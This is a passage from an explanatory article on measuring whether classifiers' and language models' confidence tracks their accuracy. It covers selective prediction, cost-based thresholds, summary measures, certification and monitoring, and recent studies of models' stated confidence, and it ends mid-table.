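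Curvature usually distorts $r$ less when accuracy always rises with confidence. If equal numbers of predictions have confidence 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 95%, $r$ is 0.33. Using the log-odds of the confidence, which spaces the three levels evenly, raises $r$ only to 0.35.

Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a single extreme value can distort $r$. Suppose an analyst correlates the log-probabilities of 100 answers with their correctness. The 80 right answers average −1.5 and the 20 wrong ones −2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, so $r$ is 0.62. If one of the right answers contains a long, unusual name and has a log-probability of −20, $r$ falls to 0.16, while AUROC only falls from 0.92 to 0.91. A large gap between the two measures is a good reason to plot the data and recalculate $r$ without the most extreme values.

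A few confident errors can matter a great deal to a user but have little effect on $r$. Classifier B is wrong on 15 of the 750 predictions to which it gives confidence 0.98. If it were wrong on 30 of them, a user who accepted only these predictions would face twice as many errors, but $r$ would fall only from 0.78 to 0.74, and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. Counting the errors at the highest confidence level separately would show this difference, and reading them may reveal a common cause.

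### A checklist

Before relying on a confidence-accuracy correlation, an analyst should check the following.

- What does each data point represent? It should be a single prediction if the user has to accept or reject single predictions.
- How accurate is the model at its highest and lowest confidence, and how many predictions are there at each?
- Do the models under comparison differ in accuracy? If so, compare their AUROCs.
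- How much does confidence vary, and did anyone remove predictions because of their confidence?
- Does the correlation hold within each task, prompt and level of difficulty?
- Does a plot show a curve, or a few extreme values that determine the result?
- How many errors did the model make with very high confidence?
- Did anything influence the confidence after the model gave its answer?
- Will the cases in use have the same mix of easy and hard questions as the test, or will someone have filtered them first?

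## Deciding which predictions to trust

A user who can't check every prediction can use *selective prediction*, which means accepting the confident predictions and abstaining on the rest. A hospital, for example, might let a classifier report the scans on which it is very confident and send the others to a radiologist. *Coverage* is the share of predictions the user accepts, and *selective accuracy* is the accuracy of those predictions.

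Setting up selective prediction takes five steps:

1. Collect predictions with known right answers and rank them by confidence.
2. Plot selective accuracy against coverage.
3. Choose a threshold, either from the costs of errors and abstentions or from a required accuracy.
4. Measure the error rate above that threshold on fresh data.
5. Keep grading a sample of predictions once the system is in use.

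### Accuracy and coverage

To draw the accuracy-coverage curve, the analyst accepts predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and calculates accuracy at each step. Classifiers A and B have only two thresholds each, because each outputs only two confidence values.

| Classifier | Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 50% | 50 | 90% |
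| A | 0.70 | 100% | 200 | 80% |
| B | 0.98 | 75% | 15 | 98% |
| B | 0.90 | 100% | 200 | 80% |

A user who wants 60% coverage from A has to pick at random among the predictions at 0.70, which gives a selective accuracy of about 87%. Adding a tiny random number to each confidence value breaks these ties automatically.

Rejecting a classifier's least confident predictions can remove most of its errors. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give the example of a network that is about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Its accuracy is about 99.5% on the 80% of images where it is most confident, so the other 20% contain more than 90% of its errors.

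The best possible curve depends only on overall accuracy. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of its predictions, a perfect ranking puts all of those first. At coverage $c$, selective accuracy is then

$$\text{best}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

For A and B, the best possible accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of 80% and 89% at a coverage of 90%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance between the best curve and the actual one the *selective classification gap*. The gap is 10 percentage points for A at 50% coverage and 2 points for B at 75%.

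When a user needs a certain accuracy, the curve shows the largest coverage that achieves it. The classifier with the best overall accuracy may not achieve it at any coverage. Galil and colleagues compared two classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the better overall accuracy, but it made so many errors at its highest confidence that its selective accuracy never exceeded 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

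### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that an error costs $c_e$, an abstention costs $c_a$, and a right answer costs nothing. If the confidence $F$ is calibrated, accepting a prediction costs $(1-F)\,c_e$ on average. Accepting is cheaper than abstaining when this is less than $c_a$, so the user should accept when

$$F > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}.$$

If the penalty is 1 for an abstention and 8 for an error, the threshold is 0.875, so the user should accept only predictions whose chance of being wrong is below one in eight. Applying this rule to the example classifiers gives the following penalties.

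| Classifier | Accepted | Errors accepted | Abstentions | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 50 | 500 | 0.90 |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 1.60 |
| B, recalibrated | 750 | 15 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

B does worse than having no classifier, because both of its confidence values are above the threshold and the user accepts everything. Recalibration lowers B's confidence of 0.90 to 0.26, so the user rejects the 250 predictions that had it and the cost falls to 0.37. A is already calibrated, and no other threshold would bring its cost below 0.90. How well confidence ranks the predictions determines how low the cost can go, and calibration lets the user find the right threshold from the costs alone.

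A user could also reach 0.37 without recalibrating B, by trying different thresholds on labelled data and finding that accepting only predictions at 0.98 is best. The advantage of calibrated confidence is that the rule still works when the costs change.

Miscalibration matters only if it puts a confidence value on the wrong side of the threshold. If an error is more than ten times as bad as an abstention, the threshold is above 0.90, and the original B still leads users to reject the predictions they should reject. If an error is less than about 1.35 times as bad, the user should accept every prediction. B's miscalibration therefore does harm only when the ratio is between about 1.35 and 10.

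The cost of an abstention should include the reviewer's mistakes on the rejected cases. If the reviewer's time costs 1, a mistake costs 8, and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of these cases, an abstention costs $1 + 0.05 \times 8 = 1.4$, and the threshold falls to 0.825. Reviewers usually receive the harder cases, so their error rate should be measured on those cases rather than on their work in general.

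Errors can also differ in severity. If the penalty is 40 for missing a tumour, 4 for a false alarm and still 1 for abstaining, the confidence threshold is 0.975 for answering "healthy" and 0.75 for answering "tumour". Confidence then has to be calibrated separately for each answer.

### Why actual curves fall short

Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper limit on the gap at each coverage $c$, made up of five terms:

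$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Inputs that do not determine the right label | More informative inputs, cleaner labels |
| Approximation error | A classifier that is worse than the best possible one on the inputs it accepts | A larger or better model |
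| Ranking error | Confidence that ranks likely errors above likely right answers | A better source of confidence |
| Statistical noise | A small test set | More labelled data |
| Residual | Imperfect training, or inputs unlike the training data | Better training, data from where the classifier will work |

The ranking error is the average chance of being right in the best possible selection of predictions, minus the average chance in the selection of the same size that the classifier's confidence produces. Statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

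The terms overlap, so we can't use them to work out what share of the gap each source causes. A is right on 90% of its most confident half, a gap of 0.10. If nothing in the inputs could have predicted those errors, Bayes noise is 0.10 and A's ranking may be perfect. If instead a better model would have got these cases right and a better source of confidence would have flagged them, approximation error and ranking error are 0.10 each, and their sum is twice the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that it is hard to attribute the gap to any one term because the terms interact.

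Their experiments change one source at a time and measure the gap averaged over all coverages. Bigger models had smaller gaps. Increasing the language model Gemma 3 from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the gap fell from 0.114 to 0.091.

The smaller Gemma model had an average gap of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the quarter the researchers classed as noisiest. They attribute the difference to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. A question can cause disagreement because it is hard rather than because it has no clear answer, so some of the difference may be approximation error.

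To test ranking, they compared four sources of confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The first was the largest softmax probability, and the second was the same probability after temperature scaling. The third came from *self-adaptive training*, which adjusts doubtful training labels towards the network's own predictions. The fourth was a *deep ensemble*, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. The full results are in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the work. Each cell shows the average gap, then the ECE.

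| Source of confidence | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.086, 0.142 | 0.033, 0.052 | 0.031, 0.066 |
| Softmax, temperature-scaled | 0.085, 0.008 | 0.033, 0.045 | 0.032, 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081, 0.116 | 0.028, 0.034 | 0.028, 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065, 0.019 | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.026, 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensemble had the smallest gap for every network, probably because separately trained networks tend to disagree on the images they get wrong. However, the ensemble requires training and running five networks instead of one.

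Another way to look for ranking error is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, that confidence is missing useful information. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that a second model could predict mistakes much better than softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than the ensemble's confidence.

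Because this test compares squared errors, it can indicate poor ranking when the only problem is poor calibration. For B, a second model that only replaced 0.90 with 0.26 would reduce the squared error by 0.102 without changing the ranking. The analyst should recalibrate the first model before running the test, or compare AUROCs instead.

### Whether recalibration helps selection

Researchers disagree on whether better calibration makes errors easier to detect. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting errors. Many of the tested methods change how a network learns. *Label smoothing*, for instance, trains it to give the right label a probability somewhat below 1, and *mixup* trains it on blends of two images. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.908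 with ordinary training, 0.869 with mixup and 0.819 with label smoothing. Label smoothing reduced the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 in all four network designs tested on CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often reduce overconfidence just by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy. If this lowers confidence on right answers at least as much as on wrong ones, the two become harder to tell apart. They also conclude that temperature scaling does not help. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem for a wider range of methods, including several applied after training.

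Galil and colleagues examined 523 ImageNet classifiers, trained by many different methods to recognise 1,000 categories. They found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC and selective accuracy, often greatly.

Rabanser and Papernot's analysis resolves part of the disagreement. Recalibration that keeps predictions in the same order, as Platt scaling normally does, leaves the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged. Changing the training method produces a different network, which may rank predictions better or worse, so the results for label smoothing and mixup are weak evidence about recalibration after training.

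Temperature scaling is harder to classify because it can reorder predictions, as in the earlier example with three labels. At a low temperature, confidence depends more on the strongest rival label and less on a long list of unlikely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, a confidence of 0.50 rises to 0.99 if the rest is spread evenly over 100 other labels, while a confidence of 0.60 rises only to 0.69 if a single rival has the other 0.40.

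This may be why temperature scaling helped more on ImageNet, which has many more labels than CIFAR-100. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that the models whose AUROC improved tended to be those given a temperature below 1. Ordinary overconfident networks need a temperature above 1, which has the opposite effect on the weights.

How often changing the temperature reorders predictions depends on the classifier. Rabanser and Papernot expect reordering to be very rare, because two predictions have exactly equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak, because once the temperature passes such a point, the order stays reversed until it passes another. In their CIFAR-100 tests, the effect on the gap was at most 0.001.

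An analyst whose classifier has many labels should compare AUROC on held-out data before and after temperature scaling, because scaling can change how the predictions rank by confidence. If a language model states a single confidence value, temperature scaling can't change the ranking, so an analyst who wants better selection needs a better source of confidence.

Some recalibration methods make selection worse. Binning gives many predictions the same confidence, so the user must choose among them at random. Rabanser's thesis listed some binning methods, and methods that adjust each label's score separately, as ways to improve ranking. Rabanser and Papernot later advised against both, citing a 2024 study in which these methods consistently lowered AUROC.

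### Summaries of the curve

An analyst comparing many classifiers or sources of confidence can summarize each with a single number, such as AUROC or the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). AURC averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all coverages, so lower is better. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same accuracy gives the average gap between the two curves.

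Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors, and propose the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC). At each coverage, it counts the accepted errors as a share of all predictions instead of accepted ones. It then averages these shares. With accuracy $a$,

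$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

| Measure | A | B | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.922 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.200 |
| AUGRC | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

B does better on all three measures, and the last two columns assume the same 80% accuracy. If two classifiers are equally accurate, AUROC and AUGRC always rank them in the same order, because AUGRC then depends only on AUROC. AURC may still rank them differently. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at the very top of the ranking adds 0.0075 to AURC, about eleven times as much as an error in the middle. For AUGRC, an error at the top adds only twice as much as one in the middle.

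Traub and colleagues compared 13 sources of confidence on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC got the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, and four of them, made with very high confidence, had a large effect on its AURC. The images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalise a classifier for labelling mistakes in the test set.

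The weight on confident errors is sometimes appropriate. A user who accepts only the most confident tenth of predictions cares mostly about errors there. Selective accuracy at 10% coverage suits this user better than any summary over all coverages, which would include many thresholds the user would never choose.

The measures can give more sharply conflicting rankings when classifiers differ in accuracy. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and always has confidence 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. The second model has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5), but the first has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.23), AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18), ECE and Brier score.

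Which model is better depends on the penalties for errors and abstentions. If an abstention has a penalty of 1 and an error has a penalty of $k$, accepting every prediction from the first model gives an average penalty of $0.05k$. Accepting only the second model's correct predictions gives an average penalty of 0.6, because the user abstains on the other 60%. The second model is therefore better if $k$ is greater than 12. A user who knows the penalties should compare models by their average penalty. A user who doesn't should use AUROC to compare ranking alone, and AUGRC to compare ranking and accuracy together.

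### Certifying the threshold

An accuracy-coverage curve is an estimate, so the threshold that looks best on it often does so partly by luck. The analyst should therefore fix the threshold, apply it to new labelled data, and calculate an upper limit on the error rate of accepted predictions.

Suppose that B makes 1,000 new predictions and the user accepts the 750 with confidence 0.98, of which 15 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Rabanser and Papernot recommend for setting conservative thresholds, finds the error rate $u$ at which 15 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

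$$\sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{750}{k} u^k (1-u)^{750-k} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about 3.1%. This method gives a limit below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. With losses of 1 and 8, the user can accept an error rate of up to 12.5%, which is well above 3.1%, so B's confident predictions qualify.

Tight limits require a lot of data. If 2% of the accepted predictions observed are wrong, the analyst would need about 2,800 of them to bring the limit down to 2.5%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the analyst needs at least 299 accepted predictions, and more if any of them are wrong.

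The limit would be too low if the analyst had tried several thresholds on the same data and kept the best. If fresh data are scarce, the analyst can name 20 candidate thresholds in advance and calculate each limit at a 0.25% chance of failure instead of 5%. All 20 limits then hold at once with at least 95% probability. For 15 errors in 750 predictions, the limit rises from 3.1% to about 3.9%.

Coverage also varies by chance. If a threshold is chosen to give 75% coverage, the actual coverage will typically be off by about 4 percentage points on 100 predictions and about 1.4 points on 1,000. This variation matters if reviewers have time for only a quarter of the cases.

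### Monitoring after deployment

The certified limit holds only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. When Rabanser and Papernot added noise, blur, fog and other distortions to CIFAR-10 images, the gap widened as the distortions became more severe. It also widened for a cancer detector when the images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. An adversary can choose inputs that don't resemble the test inputs at all.

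Coverage is the easiest thing to monitor because you can measure it without knowing the right answers. If B suddenly has a confidence of 0.98 on 90% of its predictions instead of 75%, something has changed. But a classifier can become less accurate without becoming less confident, so someone also has to grade a random sample of accepted predictions.

Suppose staff grade 100 accepted predictions a month and raise an alarm if six or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 2%, they will raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If it rises to 6%, they will notice in the first month a little more than half the time. Small monthly samples can therefore miss a threefold increase for a while, and combining several months makes it easier to detect. Staff should also grade some rejected predictions to check whether the threshold has become too strict, which wastes reviewers' time.

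### Groups that a common threshold serves badly

A threshold can work well on average but badly for some of the people it affects. Suppose the 750 predictions the user accepts from B concern two groups of patients.

| Group | Accepted | Errors | Error rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 650 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 10% | about 16% |
| Both | 750 | 15 | 2% | 3.1% |

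The overall limit of 3.1% does not apply to the second group, whose error rate is about 13 times that of the first. If an error is 8 times as bad as abstaining, accepting the second group's predictions looks slightly better than abstaining, but the upper limit on the group's error rate is above the tolerable 12.5%. If an error is 20 times as bad, the user should abstain on the whole group.

Applying the same threshold to everyone can also send far more of one group's cases to review. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may abstain disproportionately on certain groups and so increase existing disparities, a problem that Jones and colleagues observed in 2021. More abstentions may benefit a group if review means a second opinion from a good doctor, but they do harm if it means a month's delay for a loan. Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend documenting what happens to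 the cases a classifier abstains on, and reporting each part of the gap by group.

If confidence is too high in one group but is still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, recalibrating that group separately is enough, and the same cost rule works for both groups. If confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within the group, no threshold will help much, and the group needs a better classifier or human review. Either way, each group needs its own labelled data, and 100 labelled predictions give only a rough limit.

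### What people do with calibrated confidence

The cost rule assumes that the user acts on the confidence value exactly as given, but a person who sees "90%" may not. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration changes people's decisions. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, then recalibrated both with isotonic regression. The ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

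In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts. They rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the system. In the loan experiment, 175 people first rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. They gained or lost up to 10 cents per loan depending on whether the borrower repaid.

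Each participant saw one of five versions of the system. Two showed the original and the recalibrated probabilities. Two others adjusted these to allow for how people perceive probabilities, using *prospect theory*, a psychological account of decisions under risk. According to this theory, a stated probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

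With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value from an earlier survey of Americans, a probability of 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% feels like about 17%. The adjustment roughly reverses this distortion by moving the displayed probabilities towards 0% and 100%. The fifth version showed the adjusted, recalibrated probabilities but paired them with random outcomes.

Recalibration alone barely changed participants' trust in the system or the correlation between their decisions and the displayed probabilities. Only the version with random outcomes received clearly lower trust ratings. Combining recalibration with adjustment produced the highest correlation between decisions and probabilities in both experiments. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the adjusted but uncalibrated system for loans.

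Calibration may still be useful to people despite these results. Each version had only 30 or 35 participants, so the experiments could have missed a small effect. The correlation, like $r$, is also unaffected by shifts and stretches in the displayed probabilities. If all the probabilities rose by ten points and participants therefore cancelled more readily at every forecast, the correlation would stay the same. Calibration is meant to correct this kind of error. A higher correlation shows only that people followed the system more closely, which helps only when the system is reliable.

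Nizri and colleagues review other studies that also found people do not respond to confidence as the cost rule assumes. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust the model but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI adviser appeared more confident than it was, because this encouraged them to take its advice.

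Adjusted probabilities are risky in a system that also applies the cost rule. The adjustment would raise a calibrated probability of 0.80 to more than 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.875. A system that applied the rule to the adjusted value would therefore accept the prediction, at an average cost of 1.6, when abstaining would cost only 1. Software should apply the rule to the calibrated value, even if people see a different number. A user who applies the rule by hand also needs to see the calibrated value.

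## How well current language models' confidence tracks their accuracy

Current language models are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their confidence tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The size of the error depends on where the confidence comes from, when the model gives it, and how developers trained the model. Few studies report $r$, and many report only calibration error or a Brier score, so readers have to work out discrimination from other figures.

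In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of the word "True", called P(True), as the confidence. P(True) was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts. Since then, developers have trained most models to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering, which can make their confidence less reliable. Developers of many commercial models also hide the token probabilities, so researchers now mostly ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

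### Confidence stated with the answer

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 frontier models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts unavailable to the models, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model had to give a probability from 0 to 100 and was told in the prompt that 25 means a pure guess among the four options.

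The study reports no $r$ or AUROC, but its figures set a lower limit on $r$. A skill score can never exceed $r^2$, so a model with accuracy $a$ and a positive skill score has

$$r \ge \sqrt{1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)}}.$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula.

| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | Lowest possible $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
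| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | no limit |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.70 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini is more accurate, while Claude's confidence better predicts which of its answers are right. The correlations are high partly because the test mixes very different kinds of question. Most models were nearly always right on the calculations and had to guess the unknowable facts, so a model could get a high $r$ just by basing its confidence on the kind of question.

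ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. That is a strange standard for a model that is usually right. Claude Opus 4.1 fails it, yet its confidence is clearly better than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has a real problem, since nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and accuracy hardly differed between them.

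More reasoning seemed to help a little. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, but the low-effort score varied between runs by about 0.016.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that covers a wider range of difficulty. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions and committed to their main analyses before collecting the data. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The table compares GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning phase, with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

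| Question set | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy | o3 confidence | o3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading passages | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| Logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| Judging supplied answers | 76% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| Predicting age at death | 60% | 55% | 54% | 54% |

On the logic puzzles, o3 and GPT-4o were about equally confident, but o3 was right almost every time and GPT-4o about a third of the time. That made o3 underconfident by 15 points and GPT-4o overconfident by 50. People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the *hard-easy effect*. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

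The last row comes from *LifeEval*, a test that Michael and colleagues built to vary only difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability for each guess. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%.

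The researchers also regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means roughly that confidence stays the same as the chance of success falls, and 0 means that confidence falls by the same amount. The coefficient averaged 0.73 for the six models without a reasoning phase and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so the model's confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question.

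The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Like a per-question correlation, these figures are higher than $r$ computed over single answers would be. For example, if true probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions and about half the guesses succeeded, a correlation of 0.94 would correspond to an $r$ of $0.94 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.56$.

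Some reasoning models had probably also memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But memorisation can't explain the whole advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed strong signs of it in fewer than 1% of responses, and both still had a lower ECE than any of the models without a reasoning phase.

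Less has been published on newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on reading charts, with 34 questions in three variants each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, with average confidences of 97.9% and 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. These averages measure overall over- or underconfidence, not discrimination. From a harder test, in which models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, Sánchez concludes that they state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

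Developers publish related findings in their models' system cards. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1, when asked factual questions without access to sources, declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. This reflects a change in coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and provides little information about calibration.

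### Why one study finds good calibration and another does not

Godoy (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Alvorada-Bench*, calling the tested models' confidence well calibrated. Twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answered 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams under three prompts, rating their confidence from 0 to 10. The most confident responses were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

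The exams were fairly easy for these models, which answered 81% of questions correctly on average. A model that always reports 90% confidence is overconfident by only 9 points on such a test, but by 40 points on a test where it gets half the questions right. Godoy's models included GPT-4o and o3, so a better choice of models than in the study by Michael and colleagues can't explain the good result.

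A steady fall in accuracy as confidence falls is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration. Godoy presents calibration curves but no ECE, AUROC or correlation. The results also combine subjects of very different difficulty (accuracy was 93.9% in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics), so some of the pattern may arise because models are more confident in easier subjects.

In *From Conversation to Evaluation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern but drew the opposite conclusion. They asked models about software development and had them state their confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model tested, but all the models were overconfident. This study, too, plots curves but reports no correlation or ECE.

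The way researchers choose questions can affect how overconfident models look. Zhang and colleagues classed a question as difficult if at least one of four strong models got it wrong. Selecting questions that models have failed lowers accuracy much more than confidence, because most of the wrong answers did not come with low confidence. A benchmark filtered to stay hard will therefore tend to make models look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary questions.

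Model size also accounts for some of the differences. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) measured the calibration of small open models' token probabilities on 7,731 facts, using a version of ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin. The error fell from 0.395 to 0.193 between the 270-million- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and from 0.170 to 0.086 between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Larger models are also more accurate, so the hard-easy effect may again explain part of the drop.

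### Asking before and after the model solves the problem

A user may want to know in advance whether a model is worth trying on a problem. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared models' confidence before and after attempting a problem. The study first showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the question and told them to estimate, without attempting it, their chance of solving it. The models then attempted the question. Finally, they saw the question and their answer together and gave the probability that the answer was right. The test set contained 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

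| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

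In mathematics, Claude's confidence before attempting a problem predicted success no better than chance, while its confidence afterwards was quite informative. The 95% intervals are about 0.09 either side of each figure, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Kale limited every output to 450 tokens, which probably cut some long solutions short. An unfinished solution is easier to recognise afterwards than to foresee, which may explain part of the improvement.

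Solving the problem first did not always help. On the logic puzzles, Claude became more overconfident after answering, and its AUROC fell. GPT-5.4's ECE on the same puzzles fell by two fifths, but its AUROC barely changed.

Kale also examined 200 wrong answers by hand. When a model had invented a fact, its confidence averaged 84% beforehand and was still 76% afterwards, higher than when the error came from faulty reasoning or gaps in knowledge. A user who checks only low-confidence answers would therefore miss many invented facts.

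Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, raised the ECE by at most about 0.05. But on 201 questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking region, in-advance ECE rose to 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude, and AUROC fell to 0.521 and 0.558 respectively. The models' knowledge seems to have mattered more than the language, though Kale notes that the local questions differed from the others in more than one way.

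*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) also tested confidence given in advance, on unsolved problems. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers dropped 13 conjectures, most of them because someone had settled them before the model gave its probabilities.

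| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
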